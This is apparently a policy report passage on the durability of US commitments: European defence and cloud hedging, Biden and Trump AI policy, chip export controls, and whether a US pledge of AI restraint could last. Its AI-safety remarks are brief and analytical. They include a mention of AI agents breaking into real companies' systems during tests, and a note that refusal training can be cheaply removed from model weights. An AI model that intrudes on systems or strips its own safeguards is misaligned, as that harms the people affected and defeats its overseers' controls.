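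The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, a stopgap for appeals in WTO disputes, had decided only two appeals by July 2025. A more serious limit is that it covers only disputes between its members, and the United States never joined. Canada can use it against China, but if Canada wins a WTO case over American tariffs, Washington can still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

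### Borrowing for European defence

European governments prepared for a weaker American guarantee before the 2024 election, but on a small scale. In March 2024 the European Commission proposed a €1.5 billion programme for the defence industry and urged EU countries to buy half of their equipment inside the EU by 2030. In May 2025, after Trump had returned to office, the EU agreed to borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states for arms purchases, under a scheme called SAFE. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries may make up at most 35% of component costs.

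The plans of early 2024 could have done little to protect Europe by the US election that November. They aimed to give Europe enough industry to fight with less American help later. As of December 2026, the funding is fairly safe from American politics because it rests on EU law and EU borrowing. Governments approved the first loans in February 2026, but the scheme runs until 2030, and turning an approved loan into a trained air defence battery takes a long time.

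Europe depends heavily on American arms. The United States supplied 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, up from 52% in the previous five years. Some of that increase came from governments responding to Russia by buying from American factories, which could often deliver sooner.

### American AI and cloud services

Allied governments have a similar worry about computing. American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators demand data from those companies even if they store it abroad, and US sanctions can force them to drop a customer. After the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

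Several governments have set aside money for alternatives.

| Government | Sum | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | €20 billion, within a €200 billion target that relies mostly on private investors | Very large computing centres for AI |
| Canada | C$2 billion | Computing power for Canadian researchers and companies |
| Britain | Up to £500 million | A unit to support British AI companies |
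| European Commission | Up to €180 million over six years | Cloud services for EU institutions, from providers that pass tests of independence |

These totals overstate the hedging, because governments also want jobs and successful companies. Canada announced its money in April 2024, when Biden was president. The Commission's sum is the smallest but arguably the clearest hedge, because bidders are scored on how well they could resist foreign control.

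New data centres would still leave Europe dependent on the United States, since most of them will run on chips that American companies design and whose export Washington can restrict. A president can order an American cloud company to stop serving a foreign customer tomorrow, but cannot easily disable processors that a European centre already owns. Washington could still block later shipments, which the centres would need because AI chips age quickly.

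### Whether hedging invites withdrawal

Hedging costs money and adds bureaucracy even if the United States keeps every promise. Krasnoshtan notes that NSATU works alongside an older American command and a wider group of donors, so officials now have to coordinate these bodies with one another. Modest requests, such as equipment for Ukraine's special forces, can be overlooked among the army's larger needs. Rules that favour European arms may raise prices or lengthen waits.

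More seriously, preparing for a reversal could make it more likely, because a president who wants to leave could cite European spending as proof that the allies can manage. Even a good hedge can be useless if it raises the chance of a reversal enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reversal would do 100 units of damage to an ally and has a 30% chance of happening, for an expected loss of 30. A hedge that cuts the damage to 60 lowers the expected loss to 18. But if the hedge also raises the chance of a reversal to 50%, the expected loss is back at 30, and the ally has paid for the hedge as well.

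The order of events in Europe mostly counts against the idea that allies' hedging caused the US to pull back. Trump cut aid to Ukraine before the Europeans could replace it, and their large borrowing came afterwards. He has also demanded some of what looks like hedging. At his urging, NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income, and NATO presents the planned European command of NSATU, its aid and training mission for Ukraine, as part of "a stronger, fairer Alliance". American officials have been less happy about rules that steer purchases away from American companies.

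European rearmament could still encourage US withdrawals over time. The Pentagon already plans to withdraw fighters and refuelling aircraft from Europe, and each new European squadron will make the next cut easier to justify in Washington.

For now the allies have no substitute for much of what the United States provides. When Trump stopped giving Ukraine weapons, European governments and Canada began buying American weapons for it. NATO organises the purchases into packages of about $500 million, based on a list of Ukraine's most urgent needs. According to Krasnoshtan, the scheme supplies 75% of the missiles for Ukraine's Patriot systems and 90% of those for its other air defences. The allies now pay for the weapons, but Ukraine still depends as much as before on American willingness to supply them. Governments that need those missiles have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Trump,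 which limits how openly they can prepare to do without American support.

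## US AI policy under Biden and Trump

The United States has made few commitments to other countries about AI, so foreign governments must judge its reliability in this field mainly from its domestic policy. That record is short. Since governments began to treat advanced AI as a major concern, the presidency has changed parties only once, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. Trump dropped some of Biden's AI policies within days and kept others, and he has since reversed several of his own.

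| Policy | Legal basis | What Trump did | What remained in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Executive order, with reporting duties under the Defense Production Act | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Some rules on agencies' own use of AI |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Commerce Department decision, no statute of its own | Renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026 | Voluntary testing of new models |
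| Chip access rule, January 2025 | Regulation under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Shelved it in May 2025, formally rescinded it in November 2026 | Older controls on China |
| Limits on chip sales to China, 2022 and 2023 | Regulations under the same act | Tightened, loosened and tightened them again | A licence requirement for advanced chips |
| Council of Europe AI convention, signed September 2024 | Signature without ratification | Did not pursue ratification | The signature |
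| Company pledges, July 2023 | None | Obtained a second set in September 2026 | Both sets, neither enforceable |

### The 2023 order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave agencies many tasks, such as writing guidelines for testing AI models. Its toughest part required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that determine what a model does (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

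The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical capacity, such a cluster would reach the first threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used mainly to secure supplies for defence and emergencies. Critics thought he was stretching it to cover commercial software in peacetime. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

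Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. Foreign governments could have anticipated this, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order.

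Some of Biden's AI policies survived in a different form. In April 2025 the White House rewrote the rules on agencies' use of AI but still required chief AI officers and minimum precautions for high-impact systems. Reporting duties have also reappeared in state law. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have followed, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

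A president cannot revoke state laws, but Trump has tried to displace those on AI. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Only Congress could override them with much legal certainty, and WilmerHale does not expect the new Congress to do so.

### The AI Safety Institute

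In November 2023, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Biden had ordered to develop tests for AI. Congress never established the institute by statute, so Trump could have closed it, but he kept it and changed its name twice.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A September 2026 order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The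 institute was then renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI still tests new models before companies release them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do.

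The purpose has shifted towards national security and competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to study. It also tasks the centre with assessing rival countries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Cooperation with other governments has still continued. In 2026 the centre ran a joint exercise with its British counterpart. That year, the international network of AI safety institutes that Biden's administration had helped to launch, now renamed without the word "safety", published a list of testing practices.

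Without a statute, the centre has little protection from the White House. In spring 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials were concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

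The White House has also written a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but did not disclose the text or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A foreign government that wanted to rely on American testing would not know what the tests measure.

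### The chip access rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could import the chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced caps on large purchases. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models.

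Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries "while we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

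The long gap between the announcement and the repeal confused exporters, some of whom may have thought that older controls had also lapsed. In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that a November 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains.

The document that abolished Biden's tiers also brought back a smaller version of them. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS can add more countries, and in July 2026 it had eased its controls for the United Arab Emirates. Like Biden's administration, Trump's therefore sorts countries by how far it trusts them, but it does so one country at a time.

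The rule was a domestic regulation, so no partner could claim that dropping it broke a promise. Countries under the caps gained from its removal, while the 18 favoured allies lost their advantage over those countries. The allies might reasonably conclude that an American export rule is a poor basis for planning a data centre. The 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual public notice and comment, so BIS can change them almost as quickly as a president can revoke an order.

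### Chip sales to China

Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that fell just below the new limits. Trump's administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China at least four times.

| Date | Decision |
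| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way for the H200, which is more than six times as powerful by the government's own measure |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse an application to send a chip like the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, under several conditions:

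- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

At the same time, the United States raised its tariffs on chips of this kind, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The tariff gives the government a way to collect the 25% of sales that Trump had announced it would take. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government can tax them on the way in.

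The rule of 16 November 2026 deals with another route, Chinese companies' renting of computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that these data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

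The control also applies to chips that data centres bought lawfully years ago. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a US licence if it starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company. Centres that were already renting it out have 90 days to get a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The two 2026 rules are somewhat inconsistent. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so it was easier to export an H200 chip to Shanghai than to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

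The same president made all these changes of direction, so elections cannot explain them. His officials disagreed over the November rule, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pressing for it and the Commerce Department resisting, according to a CNN report cited in Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule.

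A scandal strengthened the officials who wanted tighter controls. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling added to the pressure, according to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The midterm elections 13 days earlier may also have contributed. Democrats had already begun investigating the department's approval of chip sales and were about to gain the power to issue subpoenas.

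### Summits, a convention and the United Nations

American positions at international meetings on AI changed more clearly with the president.

| Summit | US position |
| --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, as did China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused to sign, as did Britain |
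| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed a declaration on AI's benefits and voluntary cooperation |

All four declarations were at most vague political commitments. The New Delhi endorsement suggests that Trump's officials object less to signing declarations than to the kind of regulation that Vice President JD Vance criticised in Paris.

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, on 5 September 2024, four and a half months before Biden left office. Countries that join must keep their governments' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose how to deal with private companies and may exempt national security. Neither Biden nor Trump sent the treaty to the Senate. The United States would have had to change little to comply, so its failure to ratify harms its partners much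 less than its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol did.

The change was sharper at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue. The following month, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any global governance of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The administration still negotiates with individual governments, and Biden and Trump have both reached understandings with Xi Jinping on human control.

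### Two sets of company pledges

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It resembles the pledges that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023 and from nine more over the following year. In both cases, American companies promised their own government to behave carefully but made no promises to other states.

| | Biden's pledges, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
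| --- | --- | --- |
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Testing | Internal and external tests before release | Internal monitoring during training and use, with outside assessments |
| Company boards | No specific role | Independent committee receives audits and ensures that the company fixes problems |
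| Main concerns | Security, bias, privacy, labels for AI-made content | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unauthorised access, US technological lead |

Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports the accord's provisions. They go further than Biden's pledges in one respect, because they affect how a company governs itself after an audit finds a problem. The administration calls the accord "morally binding", implicitly conceding that it is not legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but neither document gives a regulator, a customer or a foreign government a right to enforce it.

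Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend a federal response to AI within 120 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027 and may show whether Trump wants more than voluntary promises.

### Support for infrastructure

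Both presidents used federal power to help companies build data centres. In his last week in office, Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centres, with conditions on clean power and labour. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own, which also opened federal land but changed the conditions and tried to speed up permits.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, has also survived. Trump called it "horrible" in March 2025 and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress did not, and his Commerce Department has continued to sign deals under it, including seven letters of intent listed by NIST and worth $874 million. The act gives American companies a strong reason to defend it, much as the law on coolants did.

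### Bills in the new Congress

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, an AI bill backed by every Democrat will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would require at least 11 Republican senators and, on WilmerHale's count of 256 House Democrats, 34 House Republicans.

These numbers make the most ambitious proposals very unlikely to become law before 2029. MeriTalk reports that Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have also proposed banning superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

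According to National Law Review, the bills most likely to pass are those with support from both parties, such as bills on children's online safety and chip exports. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote access, ten months before the administration acted. Supporters could also attach a proposal to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of most AI regulation, sees room for agreement on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

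Would any of these laws bind a later president? As with PEPFAR and the law on coolants, that depends on who has to act:

- **Chip exports.** A law that set a performance limit for chips sold to China would take the decision away from the president. A law that let the president waive the limit would change little.
- **CAISSI.** Some members have drafted bills to give the centre a statute. That would keep it in existence, but a president could still empty it, as Trump did with USAID.
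- **Audits and incident reports.** Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory reporting. Companies would have to comply under any president, though a hostile one could enforce the law weakly.
- **Liability.** Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue developers for certain harms caused by AI. Courts would hear these cases whether or not the president approved, so this law would depend least on who held office.

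Trahan's bill may be the hardest for a successor to undermine, but Trump is unlikely to sign it. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators, and only one, Josh Hawley, has proposed his own liability law.

None of these laws would in itself be a promise to another country. A partner could cite American audit rules as evidence of good intentions, but would have no legal grounds to object if Congress repealed them.

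Public opinion might change how Congress votes on AI. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. But fewer than 1% of voters in another October poll, cited by Cato, called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. A Republican senator risks little by disappointing the 66% if hardly any of them will vote on the issue. A serious accident would probably do more than the election to increase that risk.

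### Elections and events

A change is most likely to be partisan if the new party promised it beforehand and made it soon after taking office. The revocation of Biden's order meets both conditions. The refusal to sign in Paris and the votes at the UN also fit Trump's wider rejection of international bodies. Removing "safety" from the institute's name was partisan too, though its main work continued.

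The chip access rule is a mixed case. Trump's officials disliked it, but so did Nvidia and many of the countries under the caps, and a Democratic successor might well have softened it. Biden also made it easier to reverse by issuing it a week before leaving office and setting the main compliance date four months after his departure.

Events explain more of what followed. In early May 2026 there were reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release, prompted by Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. The accord came after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. The administration had begun by removing Biden's reporting duties, but within two years it was asking companies for outside audits, without any change of party. The November chip rule followed a scandal and a dispute between cabinet members.

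The 2024 election affected the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, since Kamala Harris would probably not have allowed it. But Trump himself had blocked a much weaker chip eight months earlier, and a partner that prepared for reversals only at elections would have missed most of the changes in chip policy since January 2025. The survival formula does not account for same-party reversals, which is a serious omission for chips.

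The policies that lasted had support in both parties, like the controls on China, or gave companies something they wanted, like access to federal land. Pre-release testing had some of both, since it addressed security concerns without imposing a legal duty. Even when a policy lasted, its details changed. Both presidents restricted chip exports to China, but the most powerful chip a Chinese company could lawfully buy changed several times in two years. A foreign government or a data centre's investors would need to predict that limit.

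## Whether a US pledge of AI restraint could last

An AI restraint pledge is a promise not to build certain AI capabilities, or not to use them against other states. The United States has come closest to making one in two understandings with China about keeping humans in charge of military decisions, reached under presidents of different parties.

Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Both governments said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,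 Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Trump's understanding covers much more than Biden's but is less clearly defined. In the same interview, Bessent also described it more narrowly, saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A commander who let a swarm of drones choose its own targets for an afternoon might violate the broader version but comply with the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. A person might then approve every strike without deciding anything, and the United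 States could still claim to be complying.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for that autumn as the first under Trump. The talks took place during wider economic consultations a few days before Xi visited Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

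On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reports that by the November summit the two governments had only agreed in principle to explore an incident mechanism.

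A working channel for the two countries to warn each other about a runaway AI system would be useful, but neither would give up any capability by using it. A later president could also end it by not answering. China's defence minister did much the same in February 2023, when he refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

These arrangements depend heavily on two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The two governments may also understand their agreements differently. Both announced "strategic stability" after the May summit, but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to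 Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing.

### What the continuity shows

Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy but gave China similar assurances, so the next president may well do the same. Such a promise would have a low *r* in the survival formula, where *r* is the chance that a new party reverses it.

The assurances also required little sacrifice. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear weapons, so Biden was promising what his government intended to do anyway. Trump's understanding has required no obvious sacrifice so far either. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Congress has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve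 human accountability in the use of military AI.

China cannot check either promise, because it cannot see whether a person or a program made a decision inside an American command system. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, but a president could abandon human control of some weapons with a classified order, and foreign governments might learn of it only in a war. Continuity between administrations therefore shows that presidents of both parties are willing to give this assurance, but it is much weaker evidence that either would have kept it if doing so had meant a real military disadvantage.

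### How a lead weakens the promise

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals of a more demanding promise, that it would not threaten their survival (they call this "trampling") even if it easily could. They suppose that the United States develops AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, well before any other country. That might give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field and stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible. Reassurance would still matter, because a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

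One problem with a US pledge of AI restraint is that it would have to hold when the United States is far stronger than it was when it made the pledge. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy has grown many times larger because of AI. The United States would also have less reason to fear disappointing its partners if it no longer needed them.

The type shift problem is that the government's intentions may change, either because voters elect new leaders or because the existing leaders want different things once dominance is within reach. Electoral turnover is the most predictable kind of type shift, because rivals know the date of every American election.

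Patell and Guest put this formally in an appendix. A rival can fight now at a cost of *c*, or wait. If it waits and the United States later tramples it, it loses *V*_B, which is more than *c*. Suppose the rival is certain that the present US government is restrained but sees a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time the advantage arrives. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pV*_B, so the rival waits only if

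*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B

If war would be a quarter as bad for the rival as being trampled, it will accept up to a 25% chance of an aggressive turn before it prefers to fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all elections change the party in power and that one new government in five is aggressive and stays so. The chance of an aggressive turn is then 10% after one election, 19% after two and 27% after three. The rival would wait if it expected the American advantage within two elections, but fight if it expected the advantage after three. If trampling were 20 times as bad as war, the rival would accept only a 5% chance, so it would fight even if it expected the advantage after one election.

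This calculation assumes that an aggressive government always breaks the promise. In the paper's own model of penalties, however, such a government keeps the promise if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominance, *V*_D. The rival then needs to know whether the penalty would deter the most aggressive president who might plausibly win the next election, rather than who will win.

### Which signals would bind a successor

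The paper draws on earlier international relations research for four ways to make a promise costly. It adds "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

| Method | When the United States pays | Effect on a hostile successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Deters if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | None |
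| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | None, though missed payments would warn others |
| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund for keeping the promise | Deters if the lost refund exceeds the gain |
| Foreclosure guarantee | By giving up the ability to trample | Prevents, unless the successor can rebuild the ability |

Sunk costs cannot make a pledge of restraint credible, even before an election. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, since it can dominate its rivals later. Patell and Guest show that a price high enough to make the aggressive government prefer war would therefore make the restrained one prefer war too. After an election, the money already spent gives the new president no reason to keep the pledge, since it is lost either way.

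Instalments have the same weakness. They might give some warning if an impatient successor stopped paying, but a patient one would keep paying until it was ready to break the promise.

Governments usually bind themselves by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but that probably would not be enough to hold the United States to a pledge of AI restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and a dominant country may not need the cooperation that other governments could withhold. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it might rather be an admired leader than a feared one, but they doubt that this would be enough.

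A foreclosure guarantee would be the best protection against turnover, because it would work whatever the new president wanted, but it is also the hardest to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests. Rivals would have to confirm that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that the military could turn into weapons, or help build an AI system without the same limits.

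### Who could undo each safeguard

The table applies three tests to mechanisms that might make a US pledge last. The answers are rough because the last three mechanisms do not yet exist in the form the pledge would need.

| Device | Who could undo it | How fast | Would others notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law requiring Congress's approval for a first strike | Congress by repealing it, or a president by reinterpreting it | Months for repeal, days for a new interpretation | Repeal, yes; a secret legal opinion, no |
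| Sovereignty rules in AI systems | The developer, or an agency with a copy of the model | Hours or days | Only if the published rules change |
| Verified limits on hardware | A president, by expelling inspectors | A day to expel them, months to exploit it | Yes, unless there were already hidden chips |
| AI chips held abroad | The host country; the United States only by force or by building replacements | Probably years to replace a large deposit | Yes |
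| Automatic penalties | Whoever controls the switch | Perhaps days if it is on American soil | Only with foreign inspectors on site |

Congress could require a president to consult it, or get its approval, before attacking first. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, presidents already have to report military action within 48 hours and end it after 60 days unless Congress approves, but they have found ways to avoid these limits. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities". A new law would also need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and take an hour. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert action, sometimes indefinitely.

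A good statute would still force a hostile successor to find 60 Senate votes for repeal or openly defy the law. It would protect better than a presidential order against first strikes or the appointment of restrained officials, since the next president, acting alone, could undo either. But if a president defied the statute and launched a successful first strike, no court could reverse it.

AI developers already write model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these, perhaps by referring to the UN Charter. Developers would then train the systems to refuse requests that violated it. But anyone with a model's weights can remove such training cheaply, and a rival would not know if the Pentagon had an unrestricted copy. Audits and a public procedure for changing the rules would make openly removing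 the restriction more embarrassing, but would do little about a secret copy.

### Limits on building and limits on use

A promise not to build dangerous AI is easier to check than a promise not to use it. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in *The Closing Window* that training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Inspectors can find a very large data centre more easily than a small cluster of machines in an office. Barnett therefore favours limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Under this plan, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new ones from the factory, and let other countries verify both.

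Military sites would be a serious obstacle to inspections. The United States might refuse to let Chinese inspectors into a classified data centre, and China might then reasonably suspect that the building was training a forbidden model. Hidden or smuggled chips would cause similar doubts. Chips that enforce limits themselves could make inspections less intrusive, but their designers think the technology may need several years of development.

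Turnover would do lasting damage to such a scheme if it led to even one forbidden training run. If one president expelled the inspectors and the next invited them back, the two countries could resume the old limits, provided nobody had trained a dangerous model in between. Deleting such a model would not restore trust, because no government could prove that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett rates a refusal of inspections as reversible but the development of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

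A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time even if no president reversed it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, developers would need only one eighty-first as much after a four-year presidential term. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research as well, and a later president could undermine the commitment by refusing to do either.

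### A deposit of chips and an automatic penalty

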